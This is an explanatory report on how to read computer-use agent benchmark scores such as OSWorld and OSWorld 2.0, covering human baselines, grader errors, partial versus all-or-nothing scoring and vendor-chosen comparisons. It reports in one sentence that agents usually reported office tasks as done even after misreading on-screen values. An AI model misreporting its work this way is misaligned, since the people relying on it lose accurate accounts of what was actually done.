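Announcements often compare agents with a human score of 72.36%, which comes from the original OSWorld paper. Xie and colleagues had computer science students attempt all 369 tasks. The students had basic computer skills but had not seen the tasks or used the programs before. They passed 267 tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds. OSWorld was harder for people than a sample of tasks from WebArena, of which they passed 88%, with a median time of 35 seconds.

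The students' pass rate was between about 70% and 75% for every kind of task. This suggests that unfamiliar software wasn't the only problem, because otherwise they should have done much better on everyday programs than on professional ones such as GIMP. Some of the 102 failures probably came from ambiguous instructions or faulty tasks, which the 2025 repairs partly fixed. Other likely causes are carelessness and the infeasible tasks, where a newcomer to a program can't easily tell whether a feature is missing or just hard to find.

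An agent that scores 86% has therefore beaten the 72% scored by students who were new to the programs and took an older, more faulty version of the test. Someone who edits photographs in GIMP every week would probably do much better than 72%. Two people tried every task before release, so a person who knows the software should be able to complete nearly all the feasible ones. A fair comparison with skilled users would require experienced people to attempt the current tasks and be scored by the current graders.

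### What a near-perfect score supports

A score near 90% is good evidence that an agent can do short, realistic tasks in common desktop programs on Ubuntu, most of them open source. A typical task takes a person about two minutes and involves one or two applications. Agents can do some of this work by script, so the score is weaker evidence of skill with the mouse.

The ability seems to carry over to commercial office software. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes a test of 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98% using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. The company had meant to publish a benchmark, but the best models left almost no room for improvement, and it found no fair way to make the tasks harder that still separated the top models on browser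 use. Most of the remaining lost points came from values that agents misread on the screen, and the agents usually reported the work as done anyway.

Near the top of OSWorld-Verified, grader errors make further gains hard to interpret. An agent that scores 86% fails about 51 of 361 tasks. If about one in six of those failures isn't the agent's fault, as in the OSWorld sample from *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, that is about 9 tasks, with a range of 5 to 15 given the uncertainty in the sample. A new model that scores 88% passes about seven more tasks. It may have done better work, or it may just have produced files in a form the graders happen to accept. Unless someone checks the failures, a lead of two or three points at this level isn't convincing evidence that one agent is better than another.

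*OSWorld-Pro* (Yi Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses AI judges to decide which ones an agent meets. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The lower score is odd because partial credit usually raises scores. One possible reason is that an agent can reach the right final state without meeting the expected subgoals, for example by using a script. In that case, the lower score partly measures how closely the agent followed the steps a person would take.

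### Windows and macOS

There is no comparable history for the other operating systems, because the results come from different benchmarks and editions:

| Benchmark | Result | What it can be compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Agent Arena (2024) | 19.5% for Microsoft's own agent, 74.5% for a person without help | Other results on the original 154 tasks |
| WindowsAgentArena-V2 (2025) | 36% for the best agent tested | Other results on the 141 feasible tasks |
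| macOSWorld (2025) | Just over 30% for the best commercial agents | Results on the same selection of its tasks |
| MacAgentBench (2026) | 69.2% for Qwen-CUA | Other results on its 676 tasks, ideally on the same kind of machine |

The first three results are from 2024 and 2025, when the best OSWorld scores were also far below today's, so they don't show what current agents can do. Agents that do well on Ubuntu probably do fairly well on Windows and macOS too, since the programs and on-screen tasks are similar. But a buyer can't tell from an OSWorld score how much worse an agent would do on those systems.

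### OSWorld 2.0's first results

In June 2026, models that passed about 80% of OSWorld-Verified completed only a small share of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.8 with batched actions, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.3%, and Qwen 3.7-Plus 2.8%.

Completion rates fell as tasks got longer. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison exceeded 10% on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, and every model scored zero on the 17 longer tasks. An agent with a true 10% chance on each of those 17 would complete none of them about 17% of the time (0.9¹⁷), so the result shows success was rare but doesn't prove it was impossible.

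The paper also found that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for agents. Agents failed at least three quarters of the shorter tasks, and closing the drifting pop-up on the hotel site was also hard for them. The time a task takes a person is therefore only a rough guide to how hard it is for an agent.

### Longer tasks, stricter scoring or missing abilities

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% on one of the two benchmarks and 20.6% on the other, a difference of 63 points. Using the partial score instead of binary completion raises the lower result by 34 points. But partial credit includes points for easy checkpoints, so the increase doesn't show how close the agent came to finishing, or that all-or-nothing scoring explains about half of the difference.

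A better test is how well an agent did on the tasks it didn't finish. Completed tasks score 1, so the average for the rest is

(partial score − binary completion) / (1 − binary completion)

| Agent | Binary completion | Partial score | Average on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |

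Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43% on the tasks it did not finish, so strict scoring was not the main problem. If it had been, the average would have been 80% or 90%, with one or two checkpoints missing from each task. Some attempts failed by a single detail, but most needed much more work.

Length is a better explanation, though success rates don't simply multiply over the course of a task. A task of 1.6 hours contains 48 stretches of two minutes. If Claude Opus 4.8 had an independent 83.4% chance of getting through each stretch, it would finish about 0.02% of such tasks (0.834⁴⁸), but it finished about a fifth. So its OSWorld failures can't come from a constant risk per minute, and are probably concentrated in particular tasks, some of them faulty.

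Longer tasks also require abilities that short ones barely test. In OSWorld 2.0, agents score lowest on tasks that require them to find information missing from the instruction, keep track of many items or reconcile conflicting sources. The expense claim, for example, needs personal details that appear only in an earlier report. Agents devoted less than 7% of their effort to noticing and fixing their own mistakes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* reports a similar pattern in five older benchmarks, where poor planning and failure to check results caused more of the genuine failures than misplaced clicks did.

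These explanations overlap, since forgetting a requirement does more damage in a two-hour task, and binary completion gives the whole task a zero if one requirement is forgotten. Missing abilities seem to matter most, because agents also failed most of the shorter tasks and lost nearly half the points even with partial credit.

### What later models changed

The June results went out of date within months. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, as saved in December 2026, lists MiniMax M3.1 Flash at 26.85% binary completion, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. MiniMax M3.1 Flash's predecessor, MiniMax M3, scored 4.6%.

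The newer scores are difficult to line up. Steel.dev records the conditions behind the first six in this table, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives the other five:

| Agent | Partial score | Binary completion | Test | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | OSWorld 2.0, 500 steps | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | August release | Meta |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | OSWorld 2.0 | Simular |
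| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | August release, modified tasks and grading | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | – | August release, offline tasks, best of three runs | Google |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | August release, offline tasks, best effort setting | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | – | OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks | Listed by Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% | – | OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks | Listed by Anthropic |
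| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% | – | OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks | Listed by Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5% | – | OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks | Listed by Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% | – | OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks | Listed by Anthropic |

The five OSWorld 2.1 scores can be compared with each other, but Anthropic chose and published them, and its own models take the top three places. The Gemini 4 Argon score and the first GPT-6 Astra score are roughly comparable because they share a release, a set of tasks and a measure. The scores in the other rows are best not compared with any others. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) nevertheless ranks Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 77.9% on modified tasks, directly above GPT-6 Astra, which scored 72.6% on offline tasks.

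GPT-6 Astra has a score on both editions, and the one on OSWorld 2.1 is 6.9 points higher. The model's name is the same, so the change of edition or settings must account for the difference. Comparing Claude Fable 5.2's 89.3% with the 54.8% from June would therefore exaggerate the progress, though subtracting seven or eight points would still leave a gain of about 27 points.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that the new model scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam. Those points can't be added to an OSWorld score because the two benchmarks are different.

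Later agents finish more tasks and get further on the ones they don't finish. Partial scores on unfinished tasks averaged 54% for Claude Opus 5 in Snorkel's run and 62% for Claude Fable 5.1, up from 43% for Claude Opus 4.8. Strict scoring therefore explains more of the remaining gap than it did in June. If Claude Fable 5.2 averaged between 50% and 75% on its unfinished tasks, its overall partial score of 89.3% would mean it completed between 57% and 79% of the tasks. That range is wide enough to matter to anyone deciding whether to leave the agent unattended.

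More reasoning also helps more than it seemed to in June, when the benchmark's paper concluded that extra computation raised partial credit but led to few additional finished tasks. On Snorkel's leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 completes about 19% to 22% of the tasks at low effort and 31% to 44% at maximum effort. Its completion rate rises about as much as its partial score.

Those ranges are wide because the leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 twice at every effort level, without explaining why. At maximum effort, one entry has 44.33% binary completion and the other 31.43%. No whole number of tasks out of 108 gives either figure, but 43 of 97 gives the first and 33 of 105 the second, so some tasks apparently went unscored. If the 11 missing tasks in the first entry counted as failures, its score would fall to 39.8%. The two entries may also come from different releases.

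These totals don't show whether the newer models can finish the longest tasks. The 17 tasks over 163 minutes make up 16% of the benchmark, so an agent could complete 44% of it without finishing any of them.

A partial score is also easy to mistake for a success rate. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, wrote that Simular's agent had a 73% success rate and could handle about three quarters of the tasks without human intervention. The 73% was a partial score, and the agent finished only 28.25% of the tasks. A company that used the article to plan its staffing would expect employees to finish or redo about 27 jobs in every 100, but they would have to do about 72.

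### Working through one announcement

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it called the model the world's best at computer use and reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, ahead of 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for its own GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRadar repeated the three scores without qualification. The results table and footnotes in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* contain most of the information needed to interpret them.

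The first thing to check is what the percentage measures. The 72.6% in the table is a partial score, meaning that GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 72.6% of the available points. The table doesn't give binary completion, the share of tasks completed in full. Two agents with almost the same partial score, Simular Sai and Claude Opus 5 at its second-highest effort, completed 28% and 33% of the tasks, so a third is a reasonable guess for GPT-6 Astra.

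A score also depends on which tasks the agent attempted. OpenAI used the August release and ran only the tasks that work offline. Omitting the online tasks makes the result easier to reproduce, but it also leaves out a normal part of office work, and the score can't be compared with the June results, which cover all 108 tasks.

The test settings favour a high score. OpenAI reports the best score at any effort level, so a customer who uses a cheaper setting may get worse results. It ran the tests in its research environment or through its API, and says the public product may behave slightly differently. OpenAI also simulated delays to estimate the time per task at roughly 40 minutes, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These estimates are better for comparing the two models than for predicting how long a real job would take.

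The claim to be the world's best was true only among the models with a score in the OSWorld 2.0 row. That row is blank for Claude Fable 5.1, for which Anthropic had reported 77.9%. OpenAI had a good reason to leave that figure out, since Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading. For Claude Opus 5, OpenAI used a result that the OSWorld team had reproduced under the official settings. But a model with no score listed may still be the better one. When Anthropic later listed Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's model on OSWorld 2.1, Claude Fable 5.1 was four points ahead.

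Finally, the lead over Claude Opus 5 is 2.4 points. On 108 tasks, that would equal fewer than three full tasks, and the offline set is smaller. Another run or a few grader errors could reverse this lead. The 6.9-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is more convincing, especially since the newer model also needed less time.

The announcement supports a narrower claim than its headline. At its best effort setting, GPT-6 Astra earned nearly three quarters of the points on long office and professional tasks that need no internet connection. It probably finished about a third of the tasks, and it was faster than OpenAI's previous model.
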